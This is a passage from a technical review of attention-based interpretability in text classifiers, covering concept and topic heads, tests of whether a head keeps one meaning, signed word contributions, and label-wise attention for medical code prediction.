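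Liu, Greene and Dong (2022), in *A Novel Perspective to Look At Attention*, present the bi-level attention topic model (BATM), a news classifier with two attention layers much like the AAN's. Its simpler version has no encoder, so the heads attend directly to word vectors. These vectors start from GloVe, a standard table with one vector per word, so a head gives "banking" the same relevance score in every article. Researchers can therefore list a head's topic by scoring the whole vocabulary, without collecting weights from a corpus. The drawback is that "slow" has the same vector whether it describes the service or the internet connection.

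BATM has no diversity penalty, but a variant penalizes the entropy of each head's weights to make the heads more selective. On MIND, a set of news articles in 15 categories, a mild penalty lowered the average entropy from 3.17 to 2.25, roughly equivalent to narrowing an even spread from 24 words to nine or ten. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.0%. A penalty ten times as strong put nearly all of each head's weight on a single word, and accuracy dropped to 72.9%.

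*Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, Gui and He, 2022) presents HINT, a model that separates the topic of a sentence from its bearing on the label. HINT computes two sets of attention weights for each sentence. One set produces a context vector for the classifier and tends to pick out opinion words such as "worst". The other produces a distribution over 30 to 50 topics and tends to pick out words such as "production" and "editing". The model then blends the context vectors of sentences with similar topics, averages the results and predicts a label.

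Besides predicting the class label, HINT has to use its topic distribution alone to rebuild a vector that summarizes the sentence's words. Its topics therefore have to capture what sentences are about, even if that doesn't help to predict the label. Another loss term, ‖WWᵀ − I‖², pushes the topic vectors (the rows of W) towards being perpendicular. This term has the same form as the penalty on attention weights, but it acts on parameters that all texts share.

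Yan and colleagues tested HINT's topics by deleting their top words from IMDB reviews. Deleting 60 words lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 2.3 points for the 60 words chosen by VMASK, a method that learns to mask unimportant words. Deleting only 20 words lowered accuracy almost equally for the two methods, by 1.2 and 1.1 points. HINT's 60 words include "scripts", "mysteries" and "werewolf", which are not opinion words, so sentiment classifiers may well use a film's subject as evidence.

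### Concepts that compete for words

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a concept with itself across texts. Its model, ECO-Concept, has 20 learned vectors, called prototypes, on top of the transformer RoBERTa. The model scores every word against every prototype, much as the AAN does, but then applies a sparse softmax over the concepts instead of the words. As in the Multi-Target Masker, each word distributes a total weight of 1 across the concepts, so a concept can have almost no weight in a text that doesn't mention it.

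For each concept, the model adds up the weights from all words. These 20 totals are the only input to the final layer, which multiplies them by learned class weights. If "slow" gives 0.9 of its weight to a concept whose class weight for "negative" is 2, the word adds 1.8 to the negative score. A word's contribution can't be calculated this way in the AAN, because its output network receives a blend of all the heads.

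Two loss terms shape the concepts. In each training batch, the model finds the texts in which a concept is most active. The consistency term penalizes differences between that concept's features in those texts, and the distinctiveness term rewards differences between the average features of different concepts. In a test on SciCite, which classifies citations in scientific papers, 11 of the 20 concepts had a clear meaning when both terms were used. The number fell to five without the consistency term and to three without the distinctiveness term.

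Two phrases can have similar hidden states even when a person would see no connection between their meanings, so Sun and colleagues add feedback from large language models during training.

1. GPT-4o receives the ten texts in which a concept is most active, with the concept's weight on each word. It either summarizes the concept in at most ten words or reports that it sees no common meaning.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives the summary and up to 100 other texts, and marks the words that fit.
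3. A new loss term penalizes the squared difference between these marks and the concept's weights, counting influential concepts more. If a concept has no common meaning, all its marks are zero, so training pushes its weights down.
4. After further training, GPT-4o summarizes the concepts again. The program freezes those whose meaning has not changed and repeats the process for the rest, which took at most three rounds.

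Even then, only 12 to 17 of the 20 concepts had a clear meaning, depending on the dataset. One reason may be that the model has to assign every word's weight to some concept, with no "irrelevant" option for filler words.

### How a concept gets its name

ECO-Concept's training produces names for its concepts, while a person or a program names the other models' concepts afterwards. Liu and colleagues labelled BATM's topics by hand from lists of 25 words. "Partisan" suits a list with "voter", "impeachment" and "electorate", but they also gave the label "Mood" to a list that begins with "disabling", "rebooting" and "attacker". They also report coherence scores, which measure how closely a topic's top words are associated. The "Mood" list scored 0.70, one of the higher scores they show, and a list they could only call "Unknown" scored 0.61, while a readable list about schedules scored 0.38. Neither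 a label nor a coherence score is therefore a safe substitute for looking at the words.

HINT can automatically give a topic a readable name by extracting a key phrase from whichever sentence in the current document best fits the topic. But the same topic may get a different name in the next document, so readers can't tell from the names whether its meaning has changed. Three raters with computer science degrees scored HINT's explanations at 4.28 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.06 for VMASK. Their agreement was modest (a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The raters also couldn't see what the model had used, so their scores are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

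Sun and colleagues asked 42 people how much they agreed with the language model's summaries of the concepts, and the average agreement was between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5 on all seven datasets. In a stricter test, participants saw four highlighted examples and had to find the one that came from a different concept than the other three. They succeeded 70% to 90% of the time with ECO-Concept, compared with 25% for guessing. ECO-Concept beat three other methods on every dataset, though by less than two points on two of them.

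The last test asked participants to predict the model's output, first without an explanation and then with one.

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Cockatiel (a post hoc concept method) | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

The test used 20 texts per dataset with three answers each, so ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel is one answer on beer and two on news. The explanations also showed how much each concept counted towards each class. Participants could partly infer the answer from these numbers without understanding the concepts, so the intruder test is better evidence that the concepts make sense to people.

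In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) present a model that learns concepts from task labels at several layers of a transformer. A language model proposes names for the concepts only after training, based on typical phrases and examples. They warn that these names may sound plausible even when the evidence for them is weak. They separately test whether a prediction depends on the concepts, whatever their names, by switching off those that most support it and comparing the effect with switching off the same number at random.

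### The cost in accuracy

The table compares each model with an ordinary classifier from the same paper.

| Model | Compared with | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AAN, ten heads on BERT | one head on BERT | −0.1 to −0.5 |
| AAN, ten heads on Longformer | one head on Longformer | −0.4 to −0.9 |
| ConRAT | recurrent network using the full review | 0 to −1.0 |
| BATM on fixed word vectors | BERT | −2.4 and −5.3 |
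| HINT | BERT | +0.9 to +1.5 |
| ECO-Concept | RoBERTa | 0 to +1.5 |

HINT's advantage is probably partly due to a weak baseline. BERT reached 87.6% on IMDB in tests by Yan and colleagues, but 91.2% in those by Sun and colleagues and 92.6% in those by Shi and colleagues. The data splits differ, and Yan and colleagues kept only the first part of long reviews. ConRAT learned to imitate the full-text network it is compared with. A version with five concepts scored about three points lower without this imitation.

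BATM shows the trade-off between accuracy and meaningful topics most clearly, because Liu and colleagues also built a version on contextual vectors from DistilBERT, a smaller BERT model. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on MIND and 6.0 on a second news dataset, but the topics became much less meaningful, which they attribute to the vectors mixing in information from neighbouring words. The AAN and ECO-Concept also build on contextual vectors, which lets them avoid most of the loss in accuracy. The encoder may then do much of the classification before any concept is used, and a list of keywords can't describe that part.

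Performance may also drop more on harder tasks. Ranjbar and colleagues' model performed similarly to an ordinary transformer at detecting toxic comments but worse at recognising fine-grained emotions, especially rare ones. Using a frozen encoder already trained on the emotion task closed much of the gap.

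## Whether a head keeps one meaning across sentences

Naming head 3 of a review classifier "service" implies that it will attend to words about service in reviews nobody has checked. A few heat maps can't support that prediction. Neither can evidence that the heads attend to different words from each other, since each head may still change topic from one text to the next.

Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, compared the output vectors of every pair of words in a text for each head in BERT and picked out the most similar pairs. In the last layer, most of a head's strongest pairs shared a single word, and different heads usually centred on different words. In a passage about policing at airports, one head mostly linked "airport" to other occurrences of "airport", while another linked "war", "central" and "government".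 But each head's central word changed with the text, so that word can't serve as a fixed label for the head. Some patterns did persist across texts, such as the "airport" head's tendency to link repeated words, but that is a relation between words and not a topic. The heads also differed in their outputs far more than in their attention weights, which in the last layer fell mostly on full stops and commas.

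A head deserves an aspect's name if it passes five tests:

- Its top words over many texts belong together.
- People can pick out a word that doesn't belong with them.
- It finds most mentions of the aspect and little else.
- Removing it harms predictions that rest on the aspect more than other predictions.
- Training the model again from another random start produces a matching head.

For pooling heads like those of Lin and colleagues, published evidence seems to cover only the first test and, for heads trained on aspect ratings, part of the third. Most of what researchers know about the other tests comes from studies of word vectors, related concept models and transformer heads.

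### Top words that belong together

The first test takes a head's keyword list for the whole corpus, like those of Shi and colleagues, and uses a coherence score to measure whether the words tend to occur in the same texts. One common version compares how often two words appear in the same text with how often they would by chance. If "waiter" is in 5% of reviews and "rude" in 4%, chance alone would put both in 0.2%. If both are actually in 1%, the ratio is 5 and its natural logarithm is 1.61. Dividing by −log(0.01), or 4.61, puts the score on a scale from −1 to 1 and gives 0.35. The list's score is the average over all pairs. A head that attends to "waiter" in some reviews and "parking" in others should score low.

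*Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text*, by Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, includes word lists for pooling heads like Lin's. Their model looks for unusual texts in an unlabelled collection. It pairs each head with a learned context vector, and training pulls the head's output towards that same vector in every text. This directly encourages each head to keep one meaning, which a diversity penalty doesn't do. On film reviews, one head's list included "great", "superb" and "wonderful", another's "awful", "stupid" and "inept", and a third's "plot", "storyline" and "characters".

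All three lists are coherent, but only the third is about an aspect. The other two express a sentiment that could apply to the acting, the music or anything else. Ruff and colleagues also took the words from the sentences that best fitted each context vector, so the lists show each head at its best. A head may attend to quite different words in other reviews.

### Picking out the intruder

An unreadable list can get a high coherence score, as the "Mood" topic showed earlier. Word intrusion tests the list on people instead. Chang and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for topic models, and *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes it as the de facto test of interpretability.

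The tester mixes a head's four top words with one intruder and asks people to find it. For a service head, the five words might be "waiter", "hostess", "crust", "server" and "staff". A head fails if people do little better than the 20% they would get by guessing. The intruder should rank low for this head but high for another, because people could spot a rare or odd word without seeing what the other four have in common.

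*SPINE* (2017) applied the test to the dimensions of word vectors, using crowd workers and a random sample of 300 of each model's 1,000 dimensions. Random sampling matters because researchers who choose which heads to test will tend to choose readable ones. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) gave the test to GPT-3.5 and got results consistent with those of three human annotators. The paper asked each question five times, rotating the words' positions so that a preference for one position could not decide the result.

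There appears to be no published word intrusion test of pooling heads. The nearest is the test in ECO-Concept, in which people looked for the odd one out among four highlighted texts. Whole texts suit pooling heads better than word lists do, because a head scores words in context and a list leaves that context out. Either kind of test covers only a head's strongest cases. The head with "great" and "superb" would probably pass easily, although it doesn't track any particular aspect.

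### Finding most mentions and little else

The third test compares the words a head selects with passages people marked for an aspect, such as service. Recall is low if the head attends to "waiter" but ignores "bartender", and precision is low if it attends to the pizza as well as the staff. ConRAT's developers scored their concepts this way on the marked beer reviews. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) did the same for a later concept method, which had higher precision, recall and F1 than ConRAT.

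Matching unnamed concepts to aspects by hand somewhat inflates these scores. If a model has 30 heads and a researcher picks the best match for each of five aspects, some heads will fit fairly well by luck. The researcher could avoid this by choosing the matches on half of the marked reviews and scoring them on the other half. The test also needs reviews that never mention the aspect. In reviews that don't mention service, a service head could spread its weight evenly without harm, but a sharp peak on "pizza" would count against it.

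A high score can also come from something simpler than the aspect. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) controlled well for this in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, which studied transformer heads in translation models. They recorded how often a head's highest weight linked two words in a given grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. They compared this with a baseline that always picks the most common relative position for that relation, and called a head syntactic only if it beat the baseline by at least 10%. The table gives the best head's accuracy and then the baseline's, for English-to-Russian models trained on two collections of text.

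| Relation | WMT translation data | Film subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to its subject | 45% / 35% | 77% / 45% |
| Verb to its object | 78% / 41% | 61% / 46% |
| Noun to its adjective | 74% / 72% | 81% / 80% |

The head for adjectives does barely better than the baseline, a rule that ignores grammar. Without that comparison, it would look as good as the other heads. Pooling heads need a similar check because, if most reviewers describe a beer's appearance first, a head that always attends to the opening sentence will cover most mentions of appearance.

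A language model can run a version of the third test without human marks. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), GPT-4 received texts on which a transformer head was active and texts on which it was not, and wrote a description of when the head is active. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the head's activity on ten other texts. The score is

½ (TP / (TP + FP) + TN / (TN + FN))

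TP and FP count the correct and incorrect predictions of "active", and TN and FN do the same for "inactive". If GPT-4 predicts "active" five times and is right four times, and predicts "inactive" five times and is right three times, the score is ½ (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.7. An uninformative description should score about 0.5. Ten texts are too few to distinguish 0.7 from 0.5 reliably, but using many more on a pooling head would take few resources.

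Weak activity needs checking as well as strong activity. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network to break the output of an attention layer into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature helps the model predict "board" when a word that preceded "board" earlier in the text occurs again, as in "blackboard … black". Using a simple program to recognise this pattern, they found that it was nearly always present when the feature was strongly active, but sometimes absent when the feature was weakly active. They also searched a million tokens for cases the feature had missed and read all 68 by hand. Researchers could run the same two checks on a pooling head, using a list of staff words in place of the program.

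### Removing one head

The first three tests would all be satisfied by a head that the classifier ignores. The fourth measures what the classifier loses without the head. For a pooling head, the tester replaces its row of M with zeros, or with its average over many reviews, and leaves the rest of the model alone. The tester then compares the loss of accuracy on different groups of reviews. These numbers are invented to show the possible outcomes:

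| Head removed | Loss where only the service is bad | Loss where only the food is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 8 points | 1 point |
| Head 2 | 5 points | 5 points |
| Head 3 | 0 points | 0 points |

Only head 1 behaves like a service head. Head 2 matters, but not for service in particular. Head 3 could be unused, or a near-copy could take over its role.

No published work seems to have applied this test to pooling heads. *Low Rank Factorization for Compact Multi-Head Self-Attention* comes close by comparing models with 1 to 25 heads, but each was a new model, so the results don't show what any one head did. Ranjbar and colleagues switched off their model's most supportive concepts. This tests whether the predictions depend on concepts, but not whether each concept matters mainly for its own topic.

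In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed transformer heads one at a time. In the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and in four of those cases the translations improved. At the threshold they used, about one head in 96 would seem significant by chance. They also cut a BERT model to a single head in one layer at a time. Keeping the best head lowered accuracy by less than one point, whichever layer they cut.

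These results show that heads are redundant, but not that most are useless. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads together, or 40% of BERT's, with no noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. If two heads both cover the service, removing either one alone may not affect performance, so a tester should also remove groups of similar heads. Several heads were clearly necessary in the last layer that links the translation to the source text, where leaving only one head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points.

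Voita and colleagues pruned heads while continuing to train the model. They gave every head a gate that training could close, and added a penalty for each gate left open. With 10 of 48 encoder heads left, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of its original score. On the subtitle data, it stayed within 0.25 with only four heads. The specialised heads, such as those for neighbouring words or grammatical relations, were pruned last.

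When few heads were left, some functions moved to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. If training continues during pruning, it is therefore hard to tell what a removed head originally did, because the remaining heads can learn the same function. The test in the table above avoids this problem by leaving the other parameters unchanged.

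Removing a head can also show which texts it matters for. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied two induction heads, which help a small language model continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. They removed each head and collected the predictions that worsened most. For one head, these involved more punctuation and special characters, which fits other evidence that it had partly specialised in computer code. The same procedure would suit pooling heads, since it doesn't require guessing the aspect in advance.

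The loss from removing one head is hard to interpret without a comparison. A common control is to remove randomly chosen heads, but a single random draw can mislead. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated such a control with eight more draws in two language models. In one model, the results stayed within about one percentage point. In the other, the first draw had a striking effect that turned out to come from the particular heads it included. The paper recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect. Comparison is easy in a classifier with 30 pooling heads, because a tester can remove each head in turn.

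### Heads with several behaviours

A head can pass the removal test for one aspect and still do something unrelated elsewhere. Kissane and colleagues found that one head in GPT-2 Small, a language model, helps copy digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and also helps complete web addresses. Removing it harmed each task more than removing any other head in its layer, so someone who tested only digit copying would have missed its other role.

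Researchers inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads and found only 14 heads whose features were all related. They therefore estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. The estimate depends on human judgement of small samples, and a broad theme can look like several unrelated ones.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a particularly clear case in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had studied the head for its part in tracking the width of a line of text. When Luger and colleagues looked at its behaviour across ordinary text, they found three unrelated patterns:

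- From one line break, it attends to an earlier one.
- The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first.
- In other split words, such as "interpret" and "ability", it also attends from a later part to an earlier one.

A head may compute two behaviours in the same way even if they look different to a person, so Luger and colleagues also examined the head's internal vectors. They reduced the queries, keys and outputs to the few dimensions with the most variation, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters in each. They consider this good evidence but not proof. A stronger test would be to split the head into three heads that together reproduce the original.

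Even the rule for years was narrower than the examples suggested. When different years were substituted into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. A service head could have similar gaps that a list of its top words would not reveal.

Another head shows the limits of purpose-built test sentences. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. But many of the ordinary texts in which this head was active did not clearly fit the pattern, and some weren't about places at all. Similarly, a pooling head that separates food from service in invented reviews could also be doing many other things in real ones.

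### Aspects spread over several heads

Conversely, an aspect may have no head of its own. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic in 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether features in a language model are spread over several heads. To replace an attention layer, they trained a model with 100,000 features, each able to combine the attention patterns of several heads, and compared it with a version limited to one head per feature. At the same error, the limited version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features more often linked words that seemed unrelated.

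Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence that features are spread over heads. A more flexible replacement would likely fit better anyway, so the loss of interpretability is perhaps more informative. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspected that such features exist but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

If a review classifier spread its representation of the service aspect over three heads, each head might fail the tests even though the model handled that aspect well. The failures would be evidence against using single heads as explanations, but not evidence that the model hadn't learned the aspect. Testing groups of heads could show whether the model had learned it.

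### How far the transformer findings apply

Pooling heads are simpler than transformer heads and can't show some of these behaviours. A pooling head has a fixed query, so it can't attend from "776" to "1" and from one line break to another, as the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does.

A pooling head can still have several meanings. In Lin's classifier, the same head could give high scores to both "waiter" and "parking". Its output is an average of hidden states, each with hundreds of numbers, so the output network could still distinguish the two words. Luger and colleagues likewise argue that a single transformer head's output has room for several unrelated behaviours that later parts of the model can distinguish.

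A language model has to handle far more patterns than it has heads, so a single head tends to handle several. In a restaurant classifier with 30 heads, splitting one aspect among several heads seems the bigger risk. Attention to grammar and repetition helps with translation and text prediction, so the specialised heads in those models are weak evidence of whether a model trained on star ratings will separate food from service.

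Redundancy probably carries over to pooling heads, since models with 10 to 30 of them performed much alike in Lin and colleagues' tests. The mixing of information between words probably carries over too. In one text, Luger and colleagues' places head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight from 0.87 to 0.08. A pooling head on top of a transformer receives hidden states mixed in this way, so it could keep a consistent meaning even if its heat maps and keyword lists seem to make no sense.

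### Training again from another start

A head may pass all the other tests in one trained model and have no counterpart in another. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking this in transformers, and the method works equally well for pooling heads.

1. They train the same model several times, changing only the random start.
2. They run the same texts through two of the models and calculate the cosine similarity between a head's weights in the first model and each head's weights in the second. (A value of 1 means that the weights are proportional.)
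3. They average each pair's similarity over all the texts.
4. They keep the highest of these averages as the head's best match.
5. They repeat this for every other model and average the best matches.

The service head in the four-word example has weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.50. Its similarity is 0.98 to a head in a second model with weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.40, but only 0.22 to that model's food head. It is essential to average the similarities across reviews before choosing the best match, because choosing a match separately in each review would hide heads that swap topics. If the second model's two heads swapped topics in every other review, each would average about 0.60, so the best match would also score about 0.60, whereas choosing separately in each review would give 0.98.

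Bali and colleagues trained 26 model designs, most of them 50 times each. In one eight-layer model, the heads' stability across training runs was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Stability fell sharply as the texts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so it may also be low for reviews of a hundred words or more. Weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, made the heads of deeper models much more stable and left the quality of the models' predictions almost unchanged.

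A head can also have a high match simply because many heads are alike. The early and late layers had the most stable heads, but also the heads most similar to one another. If all 30 heads of a review classifier attend to "amazing", every head will have an excellent match in the next model. A head should therefore be clearly more similar to its match than to the other heads in its own model.

Heads from different training runs can match even if they have different numbers. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the previous word developed at similar points in training across random starts, but in different positions in the network.

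No published work seems to have applied the retraining test to pooling heads, but a theoretical model suggests why it could fail. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed heads with fixed queries and no value matrices, much like Lin's. The heads have to find the one informative item in a sequence of noise. Early in training, they all move towards what the informative items have in common. Only later do they separate, each moving towards a different part of the signal. In one simulation, this second phase began after roughly ten times as much training as the first.

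All heads develop in the same way during training until small differences in their random initialization, or in the order of the training examples, make them diverge. The point at which they diverge also varies from run to run. In a review classifier, the heads might all learn general praise first and individual aspects later. If so, stopping training as soon as accuracy levels off could leave the heads only partly separated, and to a different degree in each run.

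## Separate evidence for each class

An attention weight shows how much a word counts in an average, but not whether the word counts for or against a class. In "food great service slow", one head gives "great" a weight of 0.5 and the other gives "slow" the same weight, although "great" supports a positive rating and "slow" a negative one. The output layer determines which class each word supports when it turns the heads' vectors into class scores. If that layer is linear, meaning that it only multiplies its inputs by learned numbers and adds up the results, one can calculate exactly how much each word position adds to each score.

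### Splitting a class score among the words

A linear output layer has a list of weights w(k, c) for every head k and class c, and a constant b(c) for every class. If mₖ is the vector that head k produces, the score of class c is

score(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(k, c) · mₖ

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. Each mₖ is a weighted average of hidden states, Σₜ αₖₜhₜ. Putting this into the formula gives

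score(c) = b(c) + Σₖ Σₜ αₖₜ (w(k, c) · hₜ)

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one word position, through one head, to the score for one class. The dot product depends on the class and determines the contribution's sign, and the attention weight scales it. Suppose "slow" has an attention weight of 0.5, and its dot product is −3 for the positive class and +2 for the negative class. It then contributes −1.5 to the positive score and +1.0 to the negative score.

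The table extends this to the whole text, using the hidden states and attention weights from the earlier example. Head 1 has output weights (0, 1) for the positive class and (0, −0.5) for the negative class. Head 2 has (0, 1.5) and (0, −1), in the same order. The constants are zero.

| Word | Head 1, positive | Head 1, negative | Head 2, positive | Head 2, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
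| great | +1.00 | −0.50 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| service | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| slow | −0.10 | +0.05 | −1.50 | +1.00 |
| Sum | +0.90 | −0.45 | −1.35 | +0.90 |

The positive class scores −0.45 and the negative class +0.45, so the classifier predicts a negative review with a probability of about 71%. The food head raised the positive score by 0.90, but the service head lowered it by 1.35. These opposing contributions explain the prediction for a mixed review, and the heat maps alone can't show them.

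"Food" and "service" contribute nothing to the score, although each has a weight of 0.40 in one of the heads. They show a reader what each head is about. A list of contributions would leave them out, so it is best to show the list next to the attention weights.

When a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, only the differences between scores matter, so a word that adds 5 to both classes' scores doesn't change the probabilities. Comparing a word's contributions across classes is therefore more informative than looking at each one alone. For example, "slow" favours the negative class by 1.0 − (−1.5) = 2.5 through head 2.

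A word's contribution also differs from the effect of deleting it. Across both heads, "slow" contributes −1.60 to the positive score. Removing it while keeping the other hidden states fixed raises the positive score by about 1.80, because the softmax redistributes its attention weight over the remaining words.

### Where the exact split stops

Many classifiers have a nonlinear layer between the heads and the class scores. The effect of one input to such a layer can depend on the others, as the earlier ReLU example showed, so a single number can't capture a word's contribution.

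Mrini, Dernoncourt and colleagues faced this problem in *Rethinking Self-Attention* (2019) with a parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested phrases and labels each one as a noun phrase, a verb phrase and so on. Each of their attention heads has one learned query, as pooling heads do, and a small nonlinear network follows the heads. They had to remove that network to trace what each head contributed, but this lowered the parser's F1 on English only from 96.38 to 96.17, and from 96.34 to 96.33 with a different training setting.

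But this tracing only shows how much each head adds to the vector for a phrase. Another layer with ReLU units then turns that vector into label scores, so a head's contribution to the vector doesn't show whether the head made "noun phrase" more or less likely.

Even with a fully linear output layer, the split assigns credit to positions, not words. Suppose the encoder copies half of the complaint in "slow" into the hidden state for "service", changing that state from (−2, 0) to (−2, −1). Through head 2, "service" now contributes 0.40 × 1.5 × (−1) = −0.6 to the positive score. The arithmetic is still exact, but a reader would see the neutral word "service" counted as a complaint.

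### How words acquire polarity and attention

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, analysed a classifier simple enough to avoid both problems. It has two classes, one head, a linear output and no encoder, so a word has the same vector in every text. A single score s decides the label, which is positive if s is above zero. Every word has a polarity score, the dot product of its vector with the output weights, and an attention score, the dot product of its vector with the head's query divided by a constant λ. The softmax turns the attention scores into weights, and

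s = Σⱼ αⱼsⱼ

where sⱼ is the polarity score of word j. This is the split from above with one head and one score.

Sun and Lu worked out how training changes a word's polarity and attention scores. Words that appear mostly in positive texts acquire a large positive polarity, words that appear mostly in negative texts acquire a large negative one, and neutral words stay near zero. In a positive text, giving a word more weight raises s only if the word's polarity is above the current average, so training shifts attention towards strongly positive words. In negative texts, it shifts attention towards strongly negative words. Both kinds of word therefore end up with high attention scores, which helps to explain why heat maps often highlight opinion words.

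This result depends on λ. If λ is too large, another term dominates the updates, and its sign depends on whether the query and the output weights point in similar directions. If they do, positive words gain attention and negative words lose it. Such a model might give "excellent" an attention weight of 0.6 and a polarity of 1, and "rude" a weight of 0.1 and a polarity of −6. Their contributions (weight times polarity) are +0.6 and −0.6, so the two words cancel out, but a heat map of the attention weights would shade "excellent" six times as strongly as "rude".

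The derivation assumes that every word is clearly positive, negative or neutral, and that the two classes mirror each other in the training data. Sun and Lu report that their findings held on real datasets that break some of these assumptions. But the analysis covers the easiest case, a model with no encoder, which can't represent how "not" changes the meaning of "bad" in "not bad".

### A head for every class

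Another way to tie evidence to a class is to give each class its own head, a design called label-wise attention. Researchers developed it largely for medical coding. After a hospital stay, trained coders read the patient's records and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals need for billing and statistics. When a program suggests a code, the coder checking it wants to see the passage that supports that code. One heat map for the whole document would be little help, because a typical record has many codes.

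Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, introduced the model CAML for this task. They used MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records, and predicted codes from the discharge summaries that doctors write at the end of a stay. The average summary has 1,485 words and about 16 codes, out of 8,922 possible ones. CAML works as follows:

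1. It looks up a vector of 100 numbers for each word.
2. A convolutional layer turns each stretch of ten neighbouring words into a hidden state hₙ of 50 numbers.
3. Each code l has its own query uₗ. The model computes uₗ · hₙ for every position, and a softmax over positions turns the results into that code's attention weights αₗₙ.
4. The weighted average vₗ = Σₙ αₗₙhₙ summarizes the document for code l alone.
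5. A second vector βₗ gives the code's score, βₗ · vₗ + bₗ. A sigmoid function converts it into a probability between 0 and 1.

With a sigmoid output, each code is a separate yes-or-no decision, so its probability doesn't depend on the scores of other codes. Before the sigmoid, the output is linear, and position n contributes αₗₙ(βₗ · hₙ) to the score of code l. Each hidden state depends on only ten words, which also limits the mixing between positions.

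In Lin and colleagues' classifier, any head can influence any class, and nobody knows in advance what a head will attend to. In CAML, the head for diabetes affects only the diabetes score. CAML also needs no diversity penalty, because if one sentence supports two codes, both heads should attend to it.

The attention weights still have no sign, so they don't show whether a phrase counts for or against a code. The diabetes head could put most of its weight on "no history of diabetes" in a summary while βₗ · hₙ is negative there. The phrase would then be the darkest on the heat map and the main reason for not assigning the code. Mullenbach and colleagues explained each predicted code by the position with the highest attention weight, although computing the signed contribution would have taken only one more dot product.

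Separate heads helped most when there were many classes. On the full set of codes, CAML reached a micro-F1 (the F1 score over all pairs of a document and a code) of 53.9%, compared with 41.9% for a convolutional network with max pooling. On the 50 most common codes, CAML scored slightly lower than the max-pooling network, at 61.4% compared with 62.5%. Mullenbach and colleagues suspect that the settings they had tuned on the full set did not suit the smaller one.

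### A physician's rating of the explanations

To evaluate the explanations, Mullenbach and colleagues took 100 predicted codes at random. For each code, four methods each selected the four-word phrase they ranked as most important. A physician read each phrase with five words of context on either side, without knowing which method had selected it. He marked the snippets that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

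| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression on single words | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network with max pooling | 36 | 13 |

For the code "foreign body in main bronchus", CAML found a passage about a bronchoscopy "showing large mucus plug on the left", which the physician rated highly informative. The description method chose a sentence about medication to help "your body" maintain blood pressure, apparently because it shares the word "body" with the description. For systolic heart failure, the physician didn't mark the passage CAML chose, which was about a heart valve, while logistic regression found the words "systolic dysfunction".

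With one rater and 100 codes, most of the gaps in the table are too small to rank the methods. The ratings also measure only plausibility. The description method did about as well as CAML without using any trained classifier, so its snippets can't reflect how one reached its prediction. (It had some help, because the comparison left out the 12% or so of cases in which the summary shared no words with the description.)

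Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, used a simpler model to explain DR-CAML, a variant of CAML. DR-CAML uses the official code descriptions in training so that examples of similar codes can help it predict rare ones. Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained one linear regression per code to imitate DR-CAML's output from word counts, which gives each word a fixed, signed weight for each code, much like a polarity score.

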